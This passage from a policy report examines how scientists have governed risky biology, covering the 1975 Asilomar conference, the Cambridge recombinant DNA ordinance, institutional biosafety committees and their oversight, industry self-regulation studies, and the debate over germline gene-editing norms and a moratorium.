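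to each laboratory. If H is 10 and restraint would reduce the chance of a law from 60 percent to 10 percent, restraint is worth 5. If the chance is only 5 percent to begin with, restraint is worth at most 0.5. It is also worth only 0.5 if the law is almost certain and restraint would reduce its chance from 95 percent to 90. A threat can therefore be too strong as well as too weak.

The threat does much less to deter a single laboratory, because a law would apply to every laboratory. Suppose one breach raises the chance of a law by 10 percentage points in a field of 20 laboratories. The laboratory that cheats expects to lose 1, far less than the benefit of 4 in the running example. The other 19 together expect to lose 19, so they have good reason to stop the cheat, provided they can detect and punish the breach.

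### Cambridge, 1976

In 1976 Harvard planned to renovate a laboratory for riskier genetic and viral work, and some of its biologists objected. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, Alfred Vellucci, was already feuding with the university. According to The Economist's *One city's concern*, he enjoyed threatening to turn Harvard Yard into a car park.

The city council held a hearing on 23 June, the day NIH released its Guidelines. Vellucci told Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople (MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, 1976). On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written that year, it covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4, the two highest levels of physical containment. Some later accounts describe a halt to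 all recombinant DNA research, but the earlier, more specific account is probably right.

The council also asked for a citizens' board to study the matter. The city manager expected antagonism if the board mixed supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, so he left out advocates of either side (City of Cambridge, 1976). In January 1977 the board's eight members recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH Guidelines and some extra safeguards. Vellucci wanted to extend the halt by another 90 days, but the council agreed to only 30 (Dalton, *DNA, Eventually*). On 7 February the council rejected his proposal for a complete ban. He then joined a unanimous vote for an ordinance that allowed the work (The Harvard Crimson, *DNA Is Here to Stay*).

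The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the Guidelines binding on every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it. This closed locally the gap that NIH could not close for private companies. The ordinance also added some rules:

- All P3 work had to use bacteria weakened to at least the EK2 standard.
- Laboratories had to test their modified bacteria for resistance to common antibiotics.
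- Institutions had to try to detect whether the bacteria survived in their workers, for example by monitoring the workers' gut bacteria.
- Nobody could do experiments that needed more than P3 with EK2, which ruled out cloning random DNA from adult monkey tissue.

A violation cost $200 a day, or $73,000 for a full year. Harvard could have afforded that, but the health commissioner could also close the laboratory.

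The scientists got most of what they wanted in Cambridge, partly because of their earlier work on the Guidelines. A board of laypeople could adopt these existing rules and add a few of its own. Without the Guidelines, the board would have had to write a safety code from scratch or choose between a ban and no rules.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. NIH staff under Fredrickson drafted the first, a modest, temporary measure meant mainly to override local rules.

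Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that many researchers wanted a law at first, and in the spring of 1977 urged Congress to set uniform national rules for institutions and industry. They may have preferred self-governance under the NIH Guidelines, but they thought a single federal law was better than a different ordinance in every town.

Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts proposed a much stronger bill, which would have created a national commission of 11 members, six of them not biologists, to license and inspect laboratories. It also left states and cities considerable freedom to impose stricter limits. In April the genetics department of Stanford University (1977) objected in a letter to Kennedy that renewed debate in every locality would leave the question of reasonable safety standards unsettled. Others had commercial reasons to oppose the commission. Fornell (1977),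 in *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker*, preferred the federal health department, partly because he expected it to treat the "proprietary aspects" of his institution's programmes properly.

By then many biologists no longer believed the research was dangerous. In April 1977 Roy Curtiss, an Alabama microbiologist who had attended Asilomar and built a weakened strain of *E. coli* for this research, wrote an open letter saying he had concluded that putting foreign DNA into the ordinary laboratory strain posed essentially no danger to people. In June, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that inserting DNA could not turn that strain into the cause of an epidemic. The same summer, 137 participants in the Gordon Conference signed a letter to head off restrictive legislation (Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*). Four years earlier,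 biologists at the same annual meeting had voted for the first public warning. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, thought it ironic that the legislation was advancing just as people who had raised the alarm became convinced that the work was safe.

Some people distrusted these assurances. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977) pointed out that scientists had often been wrong about the dangers of their own experiments. The Falmouth conclusion was also limited to epidemics. A strain that could never cause one might still harm a laboratory worker who swallowed it.

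Still, the lobbying succeeded. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it in the summer of 1977 after furious lobbying by Norton Zinder and other biologists, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"*. Kennedy put off action on his own bill in September and then withdrew support for it. In the House, Harvard's lobbyists drafted a text that would override local rules, and in March 1978 a congressional aide called the current bill "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form" (*Playing to Win*). That bill died too, which Xconomy attributes partly to animosity between the chairmen of the House committee and the subcommittee shaping the legislation.

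Congress had the power to act but never had a majority for any one bill. Some members wanted strong penalties, some trusted scientists to regulate themselves, and others preferred to leave the matter to local governments.

The San Francisco team that was trying to clone the insulin gene had used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and started again with an approved plasmid, but did not tell its university's committee for months. In November 1977 Senator Adlai Stevenson III questioned Boyer and the biochemist William Rutter, whose laboratory had done the cloning. He warned that if laws followed, the two men would have brought them on all their peers. Senior members of the National Academy of Sciences then came close to demanding that NIH investigate the university. Because they opposed a law, they had good reason to want NIH to punish the offenders instead.

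### Whether the threat kept the rules in place

The prospect of outside control had influenced the scientists even before the Guidelines existed. On the last evening at Asilomar, the law professor Roger Dworkin described how laboratories might be sued and suggested that the secretary of labor might get final authority over the rules. Fredrickson writes that the scientists "stiffened their resolve to close ranks" and show that they could finish what they had begun.

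The years 1977 and 1978 provide better evidence. If scientists' own fear had sustained the strict rules, NIH should have relaxed them soon after that fear faded, but it made no substantive change until the end of 1978. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, Walters suggests that the revision may have been slowed by members of Congress who seemed ready to create a new regulatory agency. He also blames the drafting mistake in the Guidelines and an activist health secretary. NIH relaxed the rules quickly in the early 1980s, when the bills were gone.

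Falling fear also helps explain why the bills failed, since scientists used the new safety evidence to argue against them. Most likely, biologists stopped worrying first, legislators followed, and NIH relaxed its rules last. If so, the threat of legislation kept strict rules in place for perhaps a year and a half after many of the scientists would have loosened them. This partly answers the worry that scientists alone will decide when a concern is over. But the threat can't explain why laboratories continued to comply in the 1980s. NIH's control of grants explains that better, and it was probably a major reason they complied in 1977 too.

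### Chemical companies under a shared threat

Researchers can't separate these causes by studying a single case, but they have compared many firms. In 1989 the main American chemical trade association created a programme called Responsible Care, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but firms set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

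*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this was enough. King and Lenox used a federal inventory of toxic emissions covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with an estimate of what was normal for its size and type of product.

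Firms that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same business, and they did not improve faster after joining. In one analysis they improved more slowly than non-members, but this gap was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. The safer conclusion is that membership brought no visible benefit. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during the period. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members did not, perhaps because critics turned to firms outside the programme.

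The study has limits. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were, and they may have made improvements that the inventory did not record, such as having fewer accidents. But the result fits the earlier calculation, since all the firms had a stake in the industry's reputation but each had little to gain by protecting it, and the association did not punish those that did nothing. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds the problem of adverse selection, in which poor performers may join because membership hides them. By 2002 an industry representative could reply that the association had replaced the old codes and introduced a compulsory security programme that outsiders verified (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)).

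King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with nuclear power. American nuclear operators also set up a body to police themselves, and the political scientist Joseph Rees judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The body had fewer members, they competed less with one another, and a federal regulator backed it. Twice the body gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

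Biology in 1977 resembled the nuclear power industry more than the chemical industry. There were fewer laboratories than chemical firms, and NIH could punish them by withdrawing grants, whereas antitrust law often limits the penalties a trade association may impose. Biologists also had a personal reason to be careful, since they would probably be the first to catch anything that escaped. Pollution hurts a chemical company mainly by damaging its reputation, which the company can also protect with advertising. But laboratories had no public inventory of accidents like the one for toxic emissions, so nobody could compare careful laboratories with careless ones in the same way.

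### Defensive scientists and hidden work

Some people think that threatening scientists with a law does more harm than good. At Asilomar, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg warned that regulating risks nobody could measure might bring police into the laboratory. A threat also discourages scientists from reporting their own mistakes, because a reported mistake may give legislators the incident they need to pass a law. This may have contributed to the delay in San Francisco, although embarrassment and the race to clone insulin would also explain it.

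There is better evidence that the threat made scientists defensive. Ursula Goodenough, a Harvard biologist, dropped out of the controversy and said "all of us were feeling very pressured". The Harvard Crimson reported that junior faculty endangered their careers if they objected to tenured colleagues' research. Silencing critics this way weakens self-governance, which depends on colleagues speaking up, as Pollack did in 1971.

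Little evidence suggests that the rules led scientists to work in secret. The Harvard biologist Thomas Maniatis moved his experiments openly to Cold Spring Harbor, where containment was tighter, and the new company Biogen put its first major laboratory in Geneva. The ordinance also did not keep the industry out of Cambridge for long. Clear rules may have helped the city's biotechnology boom, but companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so Cambridge Day probably overstates the debate's role when it credits the debate with leading to the boom.

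*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities could promise to find, report and fix their own violations in return for lower penalties. They were more likely to keep that promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment.

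The critics therefore seem to be right about direct threats, which can lead firms to make promises only to escape punishment, but less right about outside scrutiny in general, since heavy inspection made firms more likely to keep their promises. A legislature could act on both findings by inspecting every laboratory and treating leniently those that report their own mistakes. It should expect less from laboratories with bad records if they behave like the facilities in the study, where frequent past offenders were significantly less likely to do what they had promised. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

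## Biosafety committees and other local review bodies

In American biology, most of the people who check a laboratory's safety plans work for the same institution as the laboratory. An institutional biosafety committee reviews recombinant DNA and similar work at a university or company. Since 1976, NIH has required one at each institution it funds for such work, and researchers usually need the committee's approval before they start an experiment that the NIH Guidelines cover.

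A biosafety committee must have at least five members who together can judge the safety of the research. Under the rule quoted in the University of Kansas Medical Center's *Committee Membership*, at least two must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community. NIH had 312 committees registered in May 1987. According to Undark's *The Worrying Murkiness of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2022), three companies that run committees for paying clients had more than 1,000 between them by 2022, and nearly every research university had its own.

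### One protocol from start to finish

Suppose a university biologist wants to add a gene to a virus that makes people ill. Under the current Guidelines, her project goes through roughly these steps:

1. She makes the first risk assessment and proposes a biosafety level from 1 to 4, a scale much like the P1 to P4 of 1976.
2. She registers the project with the committee. At Virginia Tech, a protocol ran to between 50 and 100 pages.
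3. The chair gives the protocol to members who know the field, or to an expert elsewhere if nobody does. The committee then considers whether the proposed level is high enough and whether the rooms, equipment and staff are suitable.
4. The committee approves the project or asks for changes. It can demand stricter containment, but it needs NIH's approval to lower the level.
5. Someone inspects the laboratory. Oklahoma State University's *Application Review* makes this part of the review if the last inspection report is out of date.
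6. If there is a significant accident, the institution reports it to NIH within 30 days. It must report immediately if someone has clearly been exposed at level 2, or may have been exposed at level 3 or 4.

An ethics board for research on human subjects protects the volunteers in a study, for example by checking that they have given informed consent, while a biosafety committee protects laboratory workers, neighbours and the environment. The disputed approval in He Jiankui's case was an ethics approval. A gene therapy trial may need both reviews, because a patient could shed the modified virus and infect someone who never agreed to take part.

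Biosafety committees tend to have less staff support than ethics boards. In *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*, Johnson and Dobos (2019) report that 57 percent of the institutions they surveyed had at least one full-time employee supporting the biosafety committee, while 85 percent had one for the ethics board.

### Colleagues judging colleagues

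The main argument for local review is that local people know the work. A committee can find out whether a laboratory's airflow is reliable and whether the student doing the experiment has handled the virus before. A biosafety officer, who inspects laboratories and advises researchers, can visit the same afternoon. According to NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026), members of the American Society for Microbiology suggested giving biosafety officers more autonomy instead of requiring NIH's approval for certain experiments.

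Local review can also be quick. Advarra, a company that runs review committees, aims to review a proposal within six business days, while the federal body created by the July 2026 policy should normally take up to 90 days. Part of the difference is that the federal body reviews harder cases.

Richard Ebright, who has served on the Rutgers committee for 20 years and thinks it works well, objects to the system as a whole. He told Undark that it creates a conflict of interest by making the institution that will carry out a project fully responsible for judging it. Rules against personal conflicts do little about this, because they exclude only members who work on the project or have money in it, and every member employed by the university has some interest in its grants.

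Differences in rank add to the problem. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist, became chair of Virginia Tech's committee while he was seeking tenure, which required the approval of senior colleagues. He sometimes had to tell senior researchers that their work was not safe enough, and some of these conversations became confrontational. Adelman concluded that committees can be effective, but only with a committed chair and strong support from the university.

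A case at Montana State University shows what can happen without that support. In June 1987 Gary Strobel, who held the university's only endowed research chair, put genetically altered bacteria into 14 elm trees to test a treatment for Dutch elm disease. The Environmental Protection Agency had told him he needed its approval first. He wrote to the biosafety committee almost four weeks after starting. Its chairman had earlier asked every department about such projects, but Strobel had not replied. The committee wanted strict sanctions, but the university's president gave Strobel a personal reprimand. The agency told him to get the committee's review and a co-sponsor for any future application. The committee later concluded that the bacteria probably contained no recombinant DNA and so fell outside the NIH Guidelines, but Strobel had still broken the agency's rules.

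One reply to Ebright's objection comes from Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant, who argues that a weak committee isn't worth having because it exposes an institution to too much trouble. This is convincing for accidents that would hurt the institution's own staff or reputation, but less so for an escaped virus, because most of the harm would fall on people elsewhere.

Outside members are supposed to make the rest of a biosafety committee more impartial. About 70 percent of the committee chairs surveyed for *Biotechnology* (1987), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, agreed that they did. But these outside members came mostly from genetic engineering, and Undark found 35 years later that many were still scientists or biosafety experts. Such members can follow a technical argument, but they may share the assumptions of the researchers they are judging.

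### What the surveys found

GAO sent its questionnaire to the chairs of all 312 registered committees, and 84 percent replied. It concluded that committees generally complied with the Guidelines, and nearly all, for example, had the required two outside members. But 35 percent of chairs at public-sector institutions and 26 percent at companies thought it at least somewhat likely that research needing their approval was going on without their knowledge. Because the chairs were describing their own committees, the true position was probably no better than they reported.

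GAO could also check the answers against an earlier survey, which had identified 25 universities where researchers were considering releasing genetically engineered organisms within five years. At 16 of them, the committee's chair had not reviewed any such proposal and did not expect to in the next two years. Some of the researchers may have dropped their plans.

In 2004 Edward Hammond, who ran the Sunshine Project, a small group opposed to biological weapons, tested the committees by asking 390 of them for their minutes, which the Guidelines required them to provide to the public. Many universities declined, and some did not appear to have a working committee. Utah State University, a centre of research on biological weapons agents, could find no record that its committee had ever met.

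Hammond repeated the exercise in 2006, asking every registered committee for three years of minutes. He then compared the minutes from 100 institutions that had laboratories at level 3 or above against public databases of federal grants, as he told Congress in *Written Testimony of Edward Hammond* (Hammond, 2007). He could confirm for only 2 of the 100 that the committee had reviewed every relevant grant.

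That figure overstates the problem, because 32 of the institutions had no relevant grants in the databases. Among the other 68, the minutes covered all the grants at 2 institutions, at least half at 11, fewer than half at 28 and none at 27. Grants missing from the minutes may still have been reviewed. Only 27 percent of the committees routinely named the organisms in their minutes, so Hammond could have missed some reviews. A third of the committees reviewed only recombinant DNA, which was all the Guidelines required, and would have had no reason to discuss an unmodified pathogen. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that outsiders could not check the committees' work than that the committees failed to review research.

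Other researchers found serious problems. According to Undark, surveys in 2002, 2007 and 2010 found that many committees did not train their members and many approved projects without the full committee's input, which the Guidelines forbid. In 2010 nearly 30 institutions had no formal process to ensure that relevant experiments reached the committee. The ecologist Margaret Race, in a talk announced in CISAC's *Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2008), concluded that the system needed immediate improvement or replacement. She had worked with Hammond on his data, so her view is not fully independent of his.

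Undark ran a smaller test in October 2021, when its reporter asked eight institutions in the New York area for minutes and permission to attend a meeting. None had sent minutes after six weeks, although four eventually did and invited him to a meeting. The three meetings he observed were better than this slow response might suggest. At Columbia University, an outside member with experience of clinical research questioned whether a laboratory could keep the viruses that cause SARS and MERS from mixing. However, members may be more careful than usual when they know a journalist is listening.

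These surveys measured procedure, and there is much less evidence on whether two committees would reach the same decision on the same protocol. They could easily differ, since even members of one committee can disagree. At New York Medical College, the reporter watched members debate whether a study belonged at biosafety level 1 or 2. The best test would be to send identical protocols to many committees and compare the levels they assign.

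### Committees for hire

A clinic that runs one gene therapy trial may have nobody qualified to serve on a biosafety committee, so it can pay a company to provide the committee. Clinical Biosafety Services, founded in 2017, ran more than 500 committees by late 2021 and charged about $6,000 a year for each. The same experts can serve on hundreds of committees, joined by local people who represent each community. NIH's *Externally Administered IBC FAQs* (2011) allows this arrangement if the institution itself registers the committee and the members have the right expertise.

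Critics worry that a company known for refusing projects would lose clients. Advarra's Daniel Eisenman replies that approving unsafe work would damage the company's reputation and make its reviews less valuable. Both effects are plausible. If a company has 500 clients paying similar fees, losing one would reduce its income by only about 0.2 percent, so it may find it easier to refuse a project than a university that depends on a star researcher would. But clients can choose their reviewer, which university biologists normally cannot do. If clients choose the most lenient company, its competitors will be under pressure to become lenient too.

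### Public minutes and the draft policy of 2026

NIH made Hammond's kind of survey much easier in 2025. Institutions must now post the approved minutes of every committee meeting held since 1 June of that year, and NIH publishes the names of all committee members, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). Institutions may still redact some details, which biosafety experts defend partly because virologists have received threats and a laboratory's exact location could help a thief.

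In September 2025 NIH began a wider effort to modernise its biosafety rules, which led to the draft policy of August 2026. Besides covering more kinds of research, the draft would change what committees do:

- One member, or a small group, could approve certain kinds of lower-risk research for the whole committee, which the current Guidelines forbid.
- Committees could lower the containment for moderately dangerous agents without asking NIH.
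- Committees would have to use a standard template for their minutes, and institutions would have to post all their incident reports online.

NIH also proposes a national centre where institutions could report near misses confidentially. It would not use these reports to punish anyone unless the incident had caused an infection or a release into the environment. This resembles the leniency that Short and Toffel studied in factories, where it worked best alongside frequent inspections. Under the draft, the committee or its staff would review approved research periodically, but the draft does not commit NIH to regular inspections of its own.

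In NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026), representatives of Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of pathogen research, asked for legally binding rules that apply to everyone. They also wanted biosafety committees to have resources similar to those of other institutional review bodies.

### The review entities of July 2026

The federal policy of July 2026 adds another local body, the institutional review entity, for research that might turn out to be dangerous gain-of-function work. It must have at least five members with enough expertise in the life sciences to review such research, and none may have a conflict of interest with a project under review. The policy encourages institutions to include local people and biosafety committee members, but does not require either.

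If an investigator thinks a project might qualify, she and the entity write an initial risk-benefit analysis before she applies for federal money. If an agency then considers funding the project, the investigator and the entity write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks, and both documents go to the independent federal review body. Once the project is funded, the entity evaluates it at least once a year.

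The policy is unclear about which institutions need an entity. CITI Program, a company that trains researchers in compliance, points out that one passage requires one only where research has the potential to be dangerous, while another requires one wherever there is federal life sciences funding. The deadline is 16 January 2027 under either reading.

A harder problem is whether people who help write an assessment can also check it. Working together helps because the investigator knows the experiment best, and an entity that joins early can suggest a safer design before anyone has spent money on the original one. But people are poor at finding mistakes in their own work, and the finished analysis is partly the entity's own. The policy's conflict-of-interest rule does not address this. NIH's draft for biosafety committees handles it better, because the investigator makes the first risk assessment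 and the committee then makes an "independent" one.

The federal body provides a separate check, but it works largely from documents that the entity and the investigator wrote, and it gets any further information from them too. Suppose the entity and the federal body would each miss a serious danger in 20 percent of dangerous projects if they worked independently. If their errors are also independent, both will miss the danger in 4 percent of these projects. If the federal body relies on the entity's assessment and therefore misses 60 percent of the dangers the entity missed, both will miss the danger in 12 percent.

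The yearly evaluation is less of a problem when it concerns facts, because an entity can fairly check whether a laboratory is following a plan the entity helped write. But it is badly placed to notice that the plan was wrong. An institution could reduce this problem by having some of the entity's members help the investigator and leaving the judgement to the others, although the policy does not require this.

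### With and without a central authority

A local committee can raise p, the chance of detection in the compliance inequality, because its members are close to the work, but it can do much less about L, the loss that follows. According to NIH's *rDNA Compliance Reminder*, NIH can suspend an institution's funding for recombinant DNA research or require NIH approval in advance for every such project there. Around 2007, NIH decided that Virginia Tech's committee was not working properly and made its members re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Adelman recalls that researchers there had been used to "rubber-stamping" and took some time to adapt.

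This backing is weaker if the central authority waits for problems to reach it. Jessica Tucker, a senior NIH official, told Undark in 2022 that the agency did not audit committees because that was not really its role as a funder. The government does inspect laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, because a statute requires them to register. *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (Gottron and Shea, 2009) reports that federal auditors found 11 of the 15 universities they examined under that programme not fully compliant. Inspection under a statute therefore does not guarantee compliance, but it did let the government learn how many of those universities fell short.

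Boston and Cambridge require a biosafety committee even for privately funded recombinant DNA research. In Boston, a separate city committee must also approve all work at biosafety levels 3 and 4, and city officials inspect laboratories. Kate Mellouk, who oversees research compliance at Boston University, doubts that the local rules necessarily make anyone safer and says the delays can frustrate scientists. Boston's health commission says its inspections provide assurance that federal oversight alone cannot.

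Committees at companies outside NIH's authority had little power behind them. Even so, in 1987 the companies that had registered one, mostly by choice, often followed the Guidelines more closely than public institutions did. For instance, 73 percent of their committees had adopted emergency plans, against 41 percent in the public sector. But GAO estimated that only about half of the companies doing recombinant DNA research had registered a committee. Those that did were probably the more careful ones, and a voluntary committee could do nothing about the rest.

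## National academies and scientific summits as norm-setters

Biosafety committees apply rules that others wrote. The first version of the rules for recombinant DNA came out of the 1975 Asilomar conference, which the US National Academy of Sciences sponsored, and biologists have looked to academies and summits for norms ever since. A national academy is an honorary society of leading scientists that also advises its government but usually has no power to punish anyone.

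Whoever convenes a scientific summit has to choose the question and the participants, put the norm into words and find somebody to enforce it. The choice of question and participants largely determines whether the participants can agree. Their agreement will matter to a scientist who dislikes it only if somebody enforces it.

A convener has authority over scientists if they change their work because of what it recommends. It has legitimacy with the public if people outside the field accept that it had the right to decide. One doesn't guarantee the other. Federally funded laboratories followed what scientists agreed on at Asilomar, but sixteen months later the Cambridge city council held hearings on whether to allow some of the same work.

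### Asilomar, February 1975

Berg's organising committee limited the discussion to the hazards of the experiments and how to contain them. It left the question of whether anyone should alter organisms in this way at all for other occasions. Baltimore opened the meeting by warning participants that if they could not reach a consensus, there was nobody else to turn to.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants, including 21 journalists, in their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. Most of the other 134 were doing or planning recombinant DNA research, or knew something about its dangers. The journalists had to stay until the end and could not publish anything before then.

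The organisers made some effort to include critics. Peterson writes that they invited Jonathan Beckwith, a Harvard geneticist who belonged to Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. Beckwith could not come and suggested a younger member, but the organisers declined because they wanted senior scientists, not representatives of organisations. On the third morning, participants received an open letter from the group, which argued that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely on their own and asked participants to continue the moratorium until the public had a say. The participants did not formally discuss the letter.

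The participants nearly failed to agree even on this narrow agenda. One working group proposed sorting experiments into six classes of hazard, and a British bacteriologist made its members admit they had little experience with epidemic germs. Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the halt, now wanted to lift the halt without such restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

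Berg later recalled that the debate turned when someone suggested estimating the risk of each type of experiment and setting precautions to match, which gave participants an alternative to a ban or complete freedom. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of risk. Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature required only the ordinary practice of a clinical laboratory. Cloning random pieces of a mammal's DNA required a laboratory with inward airflow and filtered vacuum lines, as well as bacteria that could barely multiply outside it. Nobody had such bacteria yet, so some of the permitted experiments had to wait. The statement deferred the most dangerous work outright, such as cloning toxin genes.

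The organisers drafted the statement overnight before the last session. Berg wanted to avoid formal votes, but Sydney Brenner, a British member of the committee, forced one on whether work should resume with safeguards, and nearly everyone raised a hand in favour. The final vote came after the lunch bell had rung. Stanley Cohen protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. According to Fredrickson, Cohen, Watson, Lederberg and one or two others voted against it. Even five people would be less than 4 percent of the participants, excluding journalists.

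The scientists had approved a provisional text, which the organisers revised afterwards. One section, apparently about monitoring compliance, never came up for discussion, so the scientists agreed on rules but not on how to check that people followed them. The organisers left the section out of the published statement and sent the Academy a separate outline of how monitoring might work.

The day after the conference, NIH's new advisory committee met and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. That summer the committee drafted its own guidelines, which looked weaker than the statement. At a Cold Spring Harbor workshop, 48 biologists signed a protest, Berg also objected, and the committee tightened the draft in December. The protesters were able to compare the draft with a text that had already been agreed. Such a text is probably the most useful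 thing a convener can give people who want a rule kept.

### The germline statements

Gene editing produced many more statements than recombinant DNA had, but no one began enforcing any of them as quickly. In March 2015 Edward Lanphier and four colleagues argued in *Don't edit the human germ line* that scientists should agree not to alter human reproductive cells, even for research. They noted that around 40 countries already discouraged or banned such work but that many others had no explicit law on it.

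The group that had met at Napa that January asked for less. In *A prudent path forward for genomic engineering and germline gene modification*, Baltimore, Berg, Botchan and colleagues (2015) supported laboratory research but wanted to "strongly discourage" anyone, including in countries with lax rules, from editing embryos intended for birth while discussion continued. Everyone at Napa came from the United States, and several of the paper's 18 authors had founded or advised gene-editing companies.

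A broader group of conveners took over in December, when the national academies of the United States, Britain and China hosted a summit in Washington. This gave the norm a Chinese sponsor three years before He Jiankui broke it. The summit's 12-member organising committee, chaired by Baltimore, issued the statement. As the Center for Genetics and Society pointed out in *Human gene editing is a social and political matter*, the meeting was not designed to produce a consensus among its participants.

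The National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) said it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with clinical use unless scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Any use would also need regulatory oversight. The statement did not define societal consensus or name anyone who could certify that it existed. It asked the academies to lead a continuing international forum, and their presidents welcomed the invitation the same day, according to the Royal Society's *International Gene Editing Summit* (2015).

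The American academies then appointed a committee to study the subject in depth. The committee concluded in the National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017) that trials of heritable editing needed caution, "but caution does not mean they must be prohibited." More research had to come first, and trials "should be permitted only if" they then met a list of criteria. The list in the report's summary begins with the absence of reasonable alternatives and a restriction to preventing serious disease. The committee wanted continuing public input but no longer required a societal consensus.

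### Whether the 2017 wording weakened the norm

Critics thought the National Academies' report on human genome editing plainly broke with earlier norms. *New Human Gene Editing Report is "Unsettling and Disappointing"*, a press statement from the Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian group that campaigns against heritable editing, quoted the report's conclusion that trials "should be permitted" but left out the qualification that followed. Relias Media's *Committee Says Human Genome Editing Ethically Permissible*, a neutral summary, also described the change as the clearest break from earlier norms.

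The National Academies' *Statement on Call for Moratorium on and International Governance Framework* later replied that the report was restrictive, because it ruled out trials until published research had clarified the risks and benefits, and then allowed them only for compelling medical reasons under strict oversight. The report could hardly have led to a trial in the United States anyway, because since December 2015 Congress had barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering one.

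Both sides have a point, because the two sets of conditions overlap without either containing the other. Write S for safety and effectiveness, R for regulatory oversight, C for societal consensus and N for a serious medical need that nothing else can meet. The 2015 committee required

S and R and C

while the 2017 committee required

S and R and N.

The 2015 committee had also mentioned alternatives, but only as something to weigh. If editing became safe, a couple who had no other way to have a healthy child, but lived in a country where most people opposed the practice, would pass the 2017 test and fail the 2015 one. A safe, popular and well-regulated edit that duplicated an existing treatment might pass the 2015 test but fail the 2017 one.

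The new test was medically stricter but easier to misuse, because it dropped the requirement for societal agreement, the condition an ambitious researcher was least able to judge in his own favour. He could much more easily convince himself that his method was safe and his patients needed it than that society had agreed.

He Jiankui's experiment did not meet the 2017 report's criteria, since other methods could already protect the children from their fathers' HIV. The report therefore did not permit the experiment, though it may have encouraged him. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science who interviewed him at length, has argued that He Jiankui saw himself as moving in the direction that leading scientists had set. The report's wording probably weakened the restraint, mainly by suggesting that the remaining obstacles were technical.

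### The argument over a moratorium

The second summit opened in Hong Kong in November 2018, just after the news of the edited twins. In the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), Baltimore's committee condemned the experiment and wrote that any clinical use "remains irresponsible at this time". But it also announced that it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards trials, meaning the steps and standards that would lead from the laboratory to the clinic. The committee again left out societal consensus, asking instead for "attention to societal effects", and expected public acceptance to vary from place to place.

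Four months later, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing. Governments would pledge to allow none for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, consulted internationally, justified the proposed use and found broad societal consensus at home, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *One Week Later*. Eric Lander, a signatory who headed the Broad Institute in Massachusetts at the time, told Scientific American that some scientists had concentrated on winning regulatory approval instead of societal consensus.

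The call divided Asilomar's organisers. Berg signed it, but Baltimore refused. The journalist Jon Cohen (2019) reported in *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* that Baltimore agreed heritable editing was not yet safe or medically justified, but had called a ban "draconian" and saw no need for a moratorium. Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, thought national laws already amounted to a global ban and feared that the word "moratorium" would cause research to lose funding. Jin-Soo Kim, a member of the Hong Kong committee, thought it would be more effective to investigate He Jiankui and punish him appropriately. The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*, which defended the call, noted that Jennifer Doudna, a CRISPR pioneer who had helped organise both summits, also criticised it.

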